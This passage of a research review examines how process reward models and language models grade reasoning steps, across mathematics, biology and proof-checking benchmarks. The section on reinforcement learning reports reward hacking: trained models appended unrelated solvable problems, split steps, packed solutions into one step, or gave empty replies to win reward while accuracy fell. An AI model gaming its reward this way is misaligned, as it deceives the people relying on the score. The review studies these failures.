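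The best guess is an error at step 2. To make the probabilities more reliable, the researchers put about thirteen solutions, each with its supposed error marked, into one text, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They then train a PRM to propose error positions that give the whole group a high score.

Without safeguards, this procedure can easily fail. If the first step of every solution in the group is marked wrong, or if no solution has any step marked wrong, the next sign is easy to predict and the score rises whatever the solutions contain. The researchers subtract a penalty when more than about three-quarters of a group falls into these two patterns. They also reward the PRM for keeping some uncertainty about where the error is.

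On the four parts of ProcessBench, the trained PRM scored between 40 and 58, about 8 to 13 points higher than scores based on the same language model's probabilities for one solution at a time. On the hardest part, it found the first error in 34% of flawed solutions but passed only 48% of error-free ones. Its average over the four parts was 48, while Rahman and colleagues list 52 for the same language model prompted as a critic, so prompting may have done as well as this training.

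The penalty stops the labels from collapsing into one pattern, but it doesn't stop the language model from marking a plausible error as correct. A common fallacy would get a high probability of a plus in every solution that contained it, and the examples in the group would reinforce that label. As with SPARK, the researchers could tell that their PRM had learned something useful only because the test solutions had human labels.

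### Agreement among labellers in biology

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) applies PRMs outside mathematics, to questions about what happens in a type of cell when researchers reduce the activity of a gene. For instance, a question may ask whether this changes the activity of a second gene. Laboratory data give the answer, but experts would have to judge the biological reasoning that leads to it, and labelling 351,000 traces by hand was not feasible.

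Six automatic labellers graded each step. Three were the same language model with different background material, and three used Monte Carlo continuations from smaller models of the same family. The majority verdict became the label. The researchers then estimated how far to trust it from two kinds of agreement:

- Agreement on the step itself is 1 minus the variance of the six verdicts. It is 1 if they are unanimous, 0.86 if one dissents and 0.75 if they split evenly.
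- Agreement nearby is the average of that figure over the 20 most similar steps in the collection. In some versions, the steps also have to concern similar genes.

The second figure does not compare the labels that similar steps received. If the labellers unanimously passed one step and unanimously failed a near copy of it, both steps would count as being in a reliable neighbourhood.

Steps with high agreement of both kinds made up about 62% of the labels, and a PRM trained on these alone did almost as well as one trained on all the labels. A PRM trained on 100,000 traces, balanced across the levels of agreement, reached an F1 of 64.5 when picking the best of eight traces for a cell type it had not trained on. Training on all 351,000 traces gave 64.0, and taking the most common answer gave 55.6. PRMs trained on PRM800K's mathematics labels reached about 57.5, so their training in mathematics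 carried over little to gene activity.

The method doesn't need expert labels, but it still needs the answer key. The language model was given the correct answer whenever it graded a step, and the Monte Carlo labels counted continuations that reached that answer. Both kinds of label may favour invented biology. If a trace makes up a pathway between two genes and the laboratory did find an effect, a language model given that result may be less likely to reject the pathway. When a question has only two possible answers, a continuation can also reach the correct one by guessing.

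Labellers from one family may share the same false belief about a gene, and their unanimous agreement would then make the error look highly trustworthy. Chan and colleagues' mathematical guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the agreement score equals, or is close to, the probability that the label is correct. They didn't test this assumption against expert labels. Their results cover only final answers, so they show that the PRM picks better predictions, but not whether it can distinguish a real pathway from an invented one.

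### Training a model to please a PRM

So far the PRM has graded a fixed set of solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many solutions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the PRM has a weakness, the model tends to learn to write solutions that score highly because of it.

A PRM can become less useful as the model it grades improves. Wang and colleagues used one to train Mistral-7B, whose accuracy on competition problems rose from 28.6% to 33.0%. On a sample of 500 such problems, using the PRM to choose among 256 solutions gave 37.3% accuracy before training, while taking the most common answer gave 35.1%. After training, the PRM gave 41.1% and the most common answer 42.3%. They concluded that the original PRM was too weak to supervise the improved model.

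Rahman and colleagues recorded much cruder failures. Their simplest reward was the PRM's final yes or no on the whole solution. The model in training began to follow its attempt at the real problem with an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case it gave the wrong answer to a question about walking speed, then multiplied a matrix correctly and received the full reward. The average reward was close to its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems later fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this exploit by allowing only one answer, with nothing after it.

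The model also exploited rewards based on individual steps. One design gave 40% of the reward for the share of steps that the PRM passed and 60% for its final verdict. The model could raise that share without reasoning any better by splitting easy arithmetic into smaller steps. For example, if a solution grows from 19 steps to 39 and the PRM still rejects only two, the share of passing steps rises from 89% to 95%. Solutions did get longer in this way during training, and the solution to one problem went from 19 steps to 39. Another design divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, and the model put its entire solution into a single step.

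With safeguards in place, training on the PRM's final verdict produced a model that averaged 47.4% over six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 43.9% for a model trained by checking answers against the key. Some of these sets have only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score on such a set by more than three points.

The individual step grades helped noticeably only when used selectively. On three of the sets, training with the final verdict alone gave 41.1%. Adding step rewards gave 41.2% under one design and less than 41.1% under another. A third design, which ignored step grades that conflicted with the final verdict, reached 44.0%. The PRM writes out its check of every step before its final verdict, so the verdict may already reflect most of the information in the step grades.

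Gadetsky and colleagues compared their unsupervised PRM with one that differed only in learning from human labels. They used each to train models, with a reward that was roughly the lowest step score in a solution. The PRM with human labels failed sooner. One model trained on it collapsed in fewer than 50 rounds and began to give empty replies, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Two mathematics models trained on the unsupervised PRM showed no such collapse. A general-purpose model collapsed after about 100 rounds, when it began to write one correct step and stop. For example, when asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that either 2n − 7 = 3 or 2n − 7 = −3, and the PRM scored this reply at 0.99.

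The researchers then trained a PRM on the unsupervised PRM's labels by the ordinary method. The model stopped giving empty replies but wrote its full solution as a single long step. They infer that the weakness a model exploits depends more on the pattern of the labels than on the training method. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not reliably prevent or delay the collapse.

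Better labels wouldn't solve the problem shown by the reply about |2n − 7| = 3, because its only step is valid and a perfect grader of validity would also pass it. A reward based on the lowest step score is highest when a model writes only a few safe steps, unless something else requires it to answer the question.

These failures were easy to spot with known answers, because accuracy fell while the reward rose. Without a key, the rising reward would have looked like progress. There would still have been some signs, such as a sudden drop in the length of replies or a steady increase in the number of steps. Anyone who read the empty replies would also have noticed the problem. But a model that learned to write the kind of false step its PRM regularly accepts would show neither change in length nor change in step count, and only a grader that misses different errors could find the false step.

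## How well language models grade steps

A general-purpose language model could serve as that second grader. It needs only instructions, not training on step labels, and it can explain why it rejected a step. Most tests of such graders use mathematical proofs, and in most of these tests the models are better at accepting correct work than at finding errors.

Researchers set the task in four ways. The grader can give one verdict on the whole argument, label every step, name the first step with an error, or judge one step at a time, given only the premises that step may use. For the medicine trace that multiplied 20 by 15 and got 200 mg at step 2, the verdict on the whole trace should be "flawed", and the first error is at step 2. A grader given only step 3 and its premises, that a dose is 200 mg and the syrup contains 50 mg per ml, should pass the step, because 200 divided by 50 is 4. A separate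 procedure then has to combine that pass with the failure of step 2.

### Proofs by strong models

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to test graders on proofs that have no short answer to check. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Annotators, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, labelled every step using the official solution as a reference, and reviewers checked the labels in three rounds. A step was marked incorrect if it was wrong, poorly justified or built on an earlier mistake. The work took more than 500 hours and covered 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, with 1,080 steps labelled correct and 780 incorrect. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were flawless.

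The researchers tested 23 language models and six PRMs as graders. The table shows six of the language models. Its first two columns are derived from the published balanced accuracy and balanced F1 for step labels, and the last three give balanced F1 on each task.

| Grader | Correct steps passed | Incorrect steps caught | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 86 | 90 | 70 |
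| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 83 | 85 | 52 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 75 | 84 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 60 | 73 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 25 | 34 | 21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 18 | 28 | 3 |

All six models pass most correct steps, but they catch between 10% and 79% of incorrect ones, so the weak graders pass nearly everything. The models' ranking as graders roughly follows how well they solve hard problems themselves, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a grader may need some minimum ability to solve such problems.

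Scores for whole solutions are higher than scores for steps because one flagged step is enough to reject a solution, even if the grader flagged the wrong one. Finding the first error is much harder. On that task, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the better of the two final PRMs from Zhang and colleagues, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The solutions there average about nine steps, so a grader that answered "no error" half the time and otherwise picked a step at random would score about 10. Pandit and colleagues describe 37.3 as well below random guessing, but the score of 50 they give for guessing is too high.

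The PRM was still of some use, but it was far less reliable than its earlier score suggested. Harder problems and stronger models writing the solutions probably explain much of the drop. A stricter standard may also contribute, since Hard2Verify marks a true step as incorrect if it lacks adequate support.

When the researchers read the verdicts of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, they repeatedly found that it had passed reasoning that lacked support. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single value, then treated them as equal everywhere. This is like noticing that x² = 2x when x is 2 and concluding that they are always equal. Seed-OSS-36B passed the step. It also passed a proof by cases that left out a case.

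Models had mixed success at grading their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85% of those in GPT-5's. It caught errors least often in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also caught errors least often in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes may be harder to detect.

Pandit and colleagues also found that, on most problems, a model correctly labelled a larger share of its own steps than it had originally got right. They take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a low bar, because a model that marks every step as correct will label correctly the same share of steps that it got right, even though it catches no errors.

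### Where newer models stand

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on proofs whose labels come from Lean. A Claude model wrote each proof as a series of sentences, each paired with a line of Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepted any of it. The researchers then ran the Lean code. They labelled the steps before the first failure as correct, and the failing step and all later steps as incorrect. Lean can reject a line for its syntax even when the mathematics is fine, so a second model call read the error message, tried one repair and decided whether the mistake was mathematical.

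Their benchmark, LeanPRM-Bench, has 100 correct proofs and 100 flawed ones. A grader succeeds on a proof only if it labels every step correctly, so one that passes everything would score 50%. Four commercial models scored as follows, averaged over three runs:

- Claude Opus 5: 80.3%
- Claude Fable 5.1: 78.3%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 75.3%
- Claude Sonnet 5: 71.7%

In one set of runs, all four graders mislabelled the same 26 proofs. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number of proofs mislabelled by all four would have been less than one. For some of the 26, the label depends on a convention about what counts as an error. One proof stops at step 19, which defines a quantity, before reaching the conclusion. The benchmark marks that step wrong although nothing in it is false.

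Other disagreements may be errors in the labels. In an audit, Claude Opus 5 graded steps from the wider collection without seeing their labels. It judged 13 of 30 failed steps sound in each of the two largest classes of supposed mathematical error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these are correct steps whose Lean version failed for formal reasons. If the same share (43%) of the proofs the benchmark labels as flawed were actually sound, a perfect grader would score only about 78%. But language models tend to pass bad steps, so the labels may be more accurate than this audit suggests.

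The same four models had a balanced accuracy of 81% to 86% on whole solutions in Hard2Verify. GPT-5 had reached 90% in the original study a year earlier. The instructions differed, so the newer models aren't necessarily worse, but these figures show no clear progress.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Checking a grader's explanation is another way to test whether it understood the argument. For VerifierBench, part of *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs that models had written for undergraduate and doctoral problems. Experts read each proof to the end, because the first error is often a trivial slip and the real failure comes later. They separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction could repair.

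Eleven models judged whether each proof was valid and explained why. Another language model compared the explanations with the experts' notes, and its assessments agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time. In the last column of the table, a rejection counts only if the explanation also matched the experts' notes.

| Grader | Valid proofs passed | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
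|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 39% | 32% |

The graders had the most trouble rejecting invalid proofs. Even the best grader rejected only 56% of them for the right reason, and its balanced F1 was 65.1. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation, which is little help to a user who needs to repair the proof or decide whether the rejection is fair.

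GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or harmless notation as a serious fault. Intern-S2-Preview, a much smaller model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 112. On 31 doctoral problems, models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78). The correlation between proof-writing quality and balanced F1 was only 0.21, because some of the models that wrote good proofs were too strict as graders.

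These figures probably understate how well graders do on ordinary proofs, because the researchers discarded easy proofs and kept those on which Intern-S2-Preview gave conflicting verdicts in repeated checks. But the proofs people most need help with may well resemble the difficult ones.

### Grading without a reference solution

Many tests give the grader a correct solution for comparison, which it wouldn't have for an open question. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* measures how much difference this makes. The researchers put deliberate errors into correct answers to six olympiad problems, and two experts separately graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The study tests 20 models and measures agreement with a weighted kappa, in which the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the gap between the grades, so a 7 against a 0 counts 49 times as much as a 7 against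 a 6.

The experts agreed with each other at 0.76. In the main comparison, language models scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without either, the best model scored 0.53. It had to work out how to solve the problem before it could tell what the graded solution lacked. Some small models did better without the extra material, apparently because they couldn't follow the reference solution.

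Taking the most common of sixteen grades raised the kappa by about 5% on average. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* also proposes having a model write a defence of every possible grade, then repeatedly score how fair each defence is, concentrating on the promising grades. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash only matched its best result from ordinary voting. The defences refer to a reference solution, so the method doesn't work without one.

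### Making each step's premises explicit

Another approach is to make the grader write out what each step depends on. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) sorts a step's premises into three groups: statements from the proof itself, substantial results from outside it, and background rules such as routine algebra. The grader must expand the step into a detailed derivation from these premises without changing the step's line of reasoning. For every outside result, the grader must state the exact version used and give a proof or a precise source.

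Each step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" if the derivation is complete and "flawed" only if the grader can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference. A second check either confirms the flaw or reopens the step if the objection was only a quibble. The system accepts a proof when every step is verified, and rejects it when a flaw is confirmed or five attempts in a row make no progress.

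Sun tested this on 21 proofs of research-level problems from First Proof, the set that OpenAI had also attempted. A grader got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also located a faulty step. The figures are averages over three trials, except in the last row.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
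| Codex 5.4, whole proof, strict prompt | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4, explicit premises | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked to find any flaw or gap | 11 | 10 | 21 |

The full system, which uses explicit premises, rejected all ten invalid proofs. Plain sentence-by-sentence checking accepted one of them but wrongly rejected one fewer valid proof, so both methods graded the same number of proofs correctly. Ten invalid proofs are too few to establish that the system rarely accepts a bad one. A grader that accepted one in four invalid proofs would still reject all ten about 6% of the time.

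Gemini got a perfect score with a single prompt, which weakens the case for the method. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned about these proofs from public discussion, which is plausible because the problems and expert comments were online. That possibility also makes the test a poor basis for ranking any of the methods.

The three valid proofs that the full system rejected all depended on unstated conventions. One relied on specialists' assumption that a certain kind of group consists of matrices, which the general definition doesn't require. The other two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which are positive in normal practice but can be zero under the stated conditions. A specialist would have filled these gaps without noticing them. With the "open" label, a user can see which assumption to ask a specialist about, but the system loses that information when it treats a lack of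 progress as grounds for rejection.

### Allowing for doubt about earlier steps

Sun's system treats a premise as either settled or not. The method of You and colleagues, called ARES, instead lets a doubtful step count as a premise some of the time. It uses a language model to estimate E(P, H), the probability that a set of premises P supports a claim H. The score for step k is

τₖ = the sum, over every possible selection of earlier claims, of Pr(selection) × E(selection, step k)

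Suppose the starting premises support step 1 with probability 0.8. The premises support step 2 with probability 0.9 if they include step 1 and 0.2 if they don't. The score for step 2 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

There are more than a million ways to select premises from 20 earlier claims, so the program estimates the score by sampling. In each run, it keeps a step as a premise with the probability the language model assigns to that step. It can also treat the starting premises as doubtful, but keeping them all usually worked best. For a trace with m steps, N = ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²) runs are enough to put every step's average score within ε of its long-run value, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten steps, 265 runs give a margin of 0.1 with 90% probability.

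In one of the artificial logic puzzles, a trace used a rule that didn't exist to derive SG from AZ, then a real rule to derive C6 from SG. A grader that accepted all earlier steps as premises gave the second derivation a score of 1. ARES had already dropped SG, so it gave the second derivation a score of 0.

The table gives F1, averaged over good and bad steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model.

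| Data | Whole trace at once | Each step, given all earlier steps | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial logic puzzles | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Recipes with a missing ingredient or action | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics with planted errors (PRMBench) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Long traces (DeltaBench) | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

On the long traces, judging one step at a time produced almost all of the gain over grading the whole trace, and handling doubtful premises added very little. On the recipes, checking each step against the starting premises alone already scored 0.59. With a weaker language model, Qwen3-4B, ARES fell to 0.50 on the long traces and 0.52 on the recipes. ARES can limit how much an error affects later grades, but the language model still has to detect the error.

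### More thinking, repeated checks and panels

On Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-120B's balanced F1 for step labels rose from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. Strong models also found the first error more reliably when they labelled every step before identifying it. GPT-5's score rose from 70 to 76 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52 to 63, but the weaker Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45 to 34.

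Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over up to sixteen short checks by gpt-oss-20B and found no meaningful gain over a single check.

Requiring a unanimous pass is stricter, because one objection is enough to reject a proof. Kong and colleagues trained a grader on expert notes, ran it eight times on each proof and accepted only proofs that passed every time. On 94 proofs held out of training, this raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81% to 79%. The gain was larger than the loss, but much smaller than independent checks would have produced. Eight independent checks that each missed 23% of invalid proofs would all miss the same one only about once in 130,000 cases.

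A panel of different models might share fewer mistakes. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs, with a reference solution for each. Human graders had passed 341 and failed 659. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Grader | Good proofs passed (of 341) | Bad proofs passed (of 659) |
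|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 277 | 63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 303 | 120 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 325 | 183 |
| Majority of the three | 311 | 107 |
| All three | 265 | 45 |

The majority vote agreed with the human verdicts slightly less often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did alone (86.3% against 87.3%), because the two more lenient models could outvote it. Requiring all three models to pass a proof removed more than half of the majority's false passes but also rejected 46 good proofs that the majority had passed. This unanimous rule had the highest agreement with humans in this sample, 87.9%, but it was not clearly the best on 600 proofs that Grayzel had set aside for a further check. On those proofs too, it passed fewer bad proofs than the majority vote but rejected more good ones.

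Humans had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed. There were 45 of these bad proofs, and only about three would have passed all three models if the models had made their mistakes independently. Some of the 45 may be borderline, since a human grade of 5 counts as a failure and a 6 as a pass. Even so, passes from three different models are much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

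### Translating steps into Lean

A proof checker offers a different kind of evidence, but only about the statement it is given. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can fail to check the written proof. If a proof argues from a to b and then from b to c, a powerful prover may find its own route from a to c, which shows that the conclusion holds but leaves the two written steps unchecked. The translation into Lean may also change the claim. For example, if the proof states that n is even whenever n² is even, but the Lean version states that n² is even whenever n is, Lean will accept the converse of the original claim.

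FaithSieve tries to avoid both problems. A language model splits the proof into small changes in what the reader may assume or still has to prove, and rates how suspicious each one looks. The system then focuses on the earliest suspicious change, along with a few before it. It turns each into a specific claim to check, such as that a list of cases leaves nothing out, and translates the claim into Lean. Before it counts Lean's result, the language model scores how faithful the translation is:

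faithfulness = √(premise score × conclusion score) × overall score

Each score runs from 0 to 1. A translation with perfect premises but a conclusion score of 0.25 can therefore score at most 0.5. If the score is too low, the system revises the translation and tries again.

Using GPT-5.4 as its language model, FaithSieve correctly identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 285 of 350 olympiad proofs, compared with 253 when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level proofs, FaithSieve was right on 169 and GPT-5.4 alone on 150. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Lean and how much from splitting the proof into smaller claims. A language model also judges whether the Lean translation is faithful, so a misreading can get through both the translation and the check.

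When Lean fails to confirm a step, the cause may be a bad inference, a bad translation or a prover too weak to find the proof. Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how often a weak prover could mislead a grader. In *ProofGap*, they turned textbook calculus solutions into 26,116 small formal claims, each with a verified proof. An automatic solver, followed by GPT-5.6 working with a simple proof checker, proved only 30% of them in the checker's restricted language. A grader that treated every failed attempt as an invalid step would have wrongly rejected the other 70%.

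LeanPRM avoids running Lean on each new proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean only to produce 152,005 training labels, then trained a small language model on them to grade ordinary prose. This training raised the model's score on LeanPRM-Bench from 48% to 75%, compared with 60% for the same model trained on the human labels of PRM800K. The Lean-trained model also did better on Hard2Verify (73% against 63%), which has human labels, so its advantage was not limited to its own benchmark. On ProcessBench, the PRM800K version scored higher, 83 to 75. The researchers think this is mostly because ProcessBench does not count a missing justification as an error if the solution still works.

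The Lean-trained grader was only slightly better than random at picking a correct one from sixteen olympiad proofs, succeeding 35.9% of the time compared with 32.4%. No model was trained on the same proofs with labels from another source, so part of the grader's advantage may also come from training on proofs rather than PRM800K's short solutions.

### Fields without a formal language

Language models also accept flawed reasoning too often outside mathematics, as Kohli and colleagues' test on clinical reasoning showed. Anyone who uses a language model to grade legal or medical arguments therefore needs to measure how many bad steps it catches on a sample that experts have labelled. Agreement with other language models can't replace that sample. Four commercial models were wrong, by the benchmark's standard, about the same 26 proofs, and only labels from Lean revealed this.

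Several of the improvements need no formal language. A grader of legal arguments can label each step before giving a verdict, spend longer on the grading, and reject an argument if any one of several checks finds a fault. It can also list the facts, statutes and background assumptions behind each step, and mark a step as unresolved when it can't find a source. We can't infer from the gains in proofs how large the gains would be elsewhere. Unstated conventions are likely to cause more trouble in medicine and law, where experts leave out far more of what they take for granted. When a step isn't meant to follow with certainty, the grader must also judge whether the listed premises support it strongly enough.

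Mechanical checking works only partly for other kinds of tasks. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues hope to extend their approach to tasks where test programs can check code or simulators can check scientific claims. In a legal argument, a program can check the arithmetic of a filing deadline but not whether the model read the statute correctly.

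## Judging a step by whether its conclusion looks right

A grader who agrees with an argument's conclusion may pass a step that doesn't support that conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias. People tend to accept an inference if they believe its conclusion and reject it if they don't, whether or not the conclusion follows. Language models can make the same mistake when they can work out the answer themselves.

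### The syllogism experiments

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students short passages, each containing two premises, on topics such as smoking and police dogs. The students had to assume that everything in a passage was true and decide whether a given conclusion necessarily followed.

One argument was that no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. This is valid, because the cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes. Another argument reached the same conclusion from the premises that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap. This is invalid, because the premises could be true even if cigarettes were the only addictive things, as long as the cheap cigarettes weren't addictive. Other arguments had the unbelievable conclusion that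 some cigarettes are not addictive.

The table shows how often students accepted each kind of argument in this experiment and two follow-ups.

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Second | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

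In the first experiment, students were as likely to accept a believable conclusion when the argument was invalid as when it was valid. The second experiment found the same pattern using only the premises instead of a passage. In the third, the instructions stressed that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage, but students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

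Researchers still disagree about what causes belief bias, according to *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*. On one account, people check an argument carefully only if they dislike its conclusion. On another, they do check it, but rely on their beliefs when the premises allow the conclusion without requiring it. A grader with the first problem needs to check more, while one with the second needs to understand that a conclusion follows only if the premises require it.

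Evans and colleagues also had some students think aloud. When an argument was invalid but believable, students who mentioned only the conclusion accepted it 73% of the time, while those who started from the premises accepted it 54% of the time. Starting from the premises may help, but the students chose their own approach, so better reasoners may have been more likely to do so.

### Right answers with damaged reasoning

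Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, looked for a similar weakness in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long traces before answering. They took school and competition mathematics problems with correct solutions, then damaged the reasoning but kept the right answer. Their Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR) dataset has 1,001 such solutions, with four kinds of damage:

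- Missing premises: the question no longer contains a fact that the solution uses.
- Shuffled reasoning: the steps are in random order, so some use results that come later.
- Missing reasoning: the solution lacks an essential step.
- Circular reasoning: the solution asserts the answer in academic-sounding language without deriving it.

Graders gave each solution a mark from 0 to 3, and any mark below 3 counted as catching the flaw. They had instructions to grade strictly on the reasoning, with six marked examples. Two control sets had 861 solutions each. One contained the undamaged originals, and the other solutions with both bad reasoning and wrong answers.

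All nine models graded well when the answer reliably showed whether the reasoning was sound. Each gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and caught at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. Each also solved at least 94.7% of the original problems itself. Most did much worse on the damaged solutions with right answers. The table includes five of the models, a PRM and a group of human graders.

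| Grader | Flawed solutions with right answers caught |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.8% |
| People | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

The human graders were 195 American adults with at least a secondary education. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions, all based on grade-school mathematics. They solved 80.8% of the problems correctly, accepted 83.1% of the sound solutions and caught 80.3% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. Their detection rate was only about six points lower for flawed solutions with right answers, while GPT-5's was at least 46 points lower.

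The comparison between people and models is approximate because the models also graded harder competition problems. People were also stricter in general, failing 17% of the sound solutions, while no model failed more than 9.5%. Across sound and damaged solutions, balanced accuracy is 79% for people, between 71% and 74% for GPT-5, and at least 87% for Claude Fable 5. The best recent model was better than these people at telling sound solutions from damaged ones, though it still gave full marks to one damaged solution in six.

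Some of the supposed errors are also debatable. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution says that 40 miles remain after the first stop, so he travelled 25 miles between stops. It doesn't show the subtraction of 15 from 40. Many teachers would give this full marks, and the human graders were close to chance on solutions with missing steps. None of the six marked examples showed a missing step. Shuffled solutions are similarly debatable, because every line can be true and a reader can put them back in order. Low scores on missing and shuffled steps may partly reflect a more lenient standard.

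Missing premises are a clearer test, because a solution that uses an invented fact is unsound by any standard. Sun and colleagues separately studied three openly available models, which caught between 63% and 73% of these solutions. The models caught at least 88% of the circular solutions, but no more than half of the shuffled ones or those with missing steps.

### Evidence that the answer influences the verdict

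The two sets of flawed solutions also differed in the type of flaw. Those with wrong answers typically contained a calculation or logic error, which may be easier to notice than a deleted line. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for more direct evidence that the right answer was misleading the graders.

Claude Haiku 5.5 classified the graders' written reasoning. On many damaged solutions, the grader solved the problem itself, confirmed that the answers matched, and then either missed the flaw or excused it. DeepSeek R1 noticed the gap in the cycling solution, for example, but assumed that the student had done the subtraction "internally". The classifications matched human ones in about three-quarters of 100 cases, so they are only a rough guide. The written reasoning may also leave out what determined the verdict.

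The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a solution is sound. In GPT-oss-20B, a probe trained on solutions that the model had graded correctly was about 89% accurate on other such solutions, but did worse than chance on damaged solutions that the model had wrongly graded as sound. Sun and colleagues conclude that the right answer had corrupted the model's representation of the reasoning. But in the probe's training data, the correct label always matched the model's verdict, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict instead. In that case, it would fail whenever the verdict was wrong.

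A different probe, trained on all the cases, avoids that problem. The table gives the range of results for the three open models.

| Damage | Flaws caught by the model's verdict | Flaws caught by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 88–100% | 96–98% |
| Missing premises | 63–73% | 66–78% |
| Missing reasoning | 14–41% | 57–70% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 17–50% | 84–93% |

The models' internal activity carried information about the order of the steps, but their verdicts often did not reflect it, perhaps because the models did not treat out-of-order steps as errors. The probe was little better than the verdicts at detecting missing premises, so the models seem not to have detected many of those flaws at all.

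The strongest evidence comes from changing the answer and leaving the reasoning alone. Sun and colleagues took damaged solutions that a model had judged correct and added 1 to the final answer. Across four open models, this changed 50% to 87% of the verdicts to incorrect. They also left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal representation of the right answer with that of the wrong one. This changed 52% to 86% of the verdicts, and it had an effect for every kind of damage they could test.

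The answer therefore causally affects the verdict. But changing it also gives the grader a new and legitimate reason to reject the solution, because the answer no longer matches the steps. In one case, GPT-oss-20B had passed an algebra solution made of empty phrases, calling the explanation verbose but essentially correct. After the answer was changed, it rejected the solution, citing a coefficient of 22 instead of 21. Models don't necessarily check the steps any better once the right answer is gone.

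An appendix to the study shows that PRMs had similar trouble. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 94% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but 68% of those with right answers, and only 49% of those with missing steps. Two other PRMs and a model that scores whole solutions caught between 42% and 68% of the flawed solutions with right answers.

This PRM reads from left to right and scores each step before the answer appears, so the final answer can't directly cause these failures. Sun and colleagues suggest that PRMs give too little weight to the earlier text, so a step can pass because it looks right in isolation. They also blame training labels based on whether a model can reach the right answer from a given step, since a strong model can often fill in a missing line.

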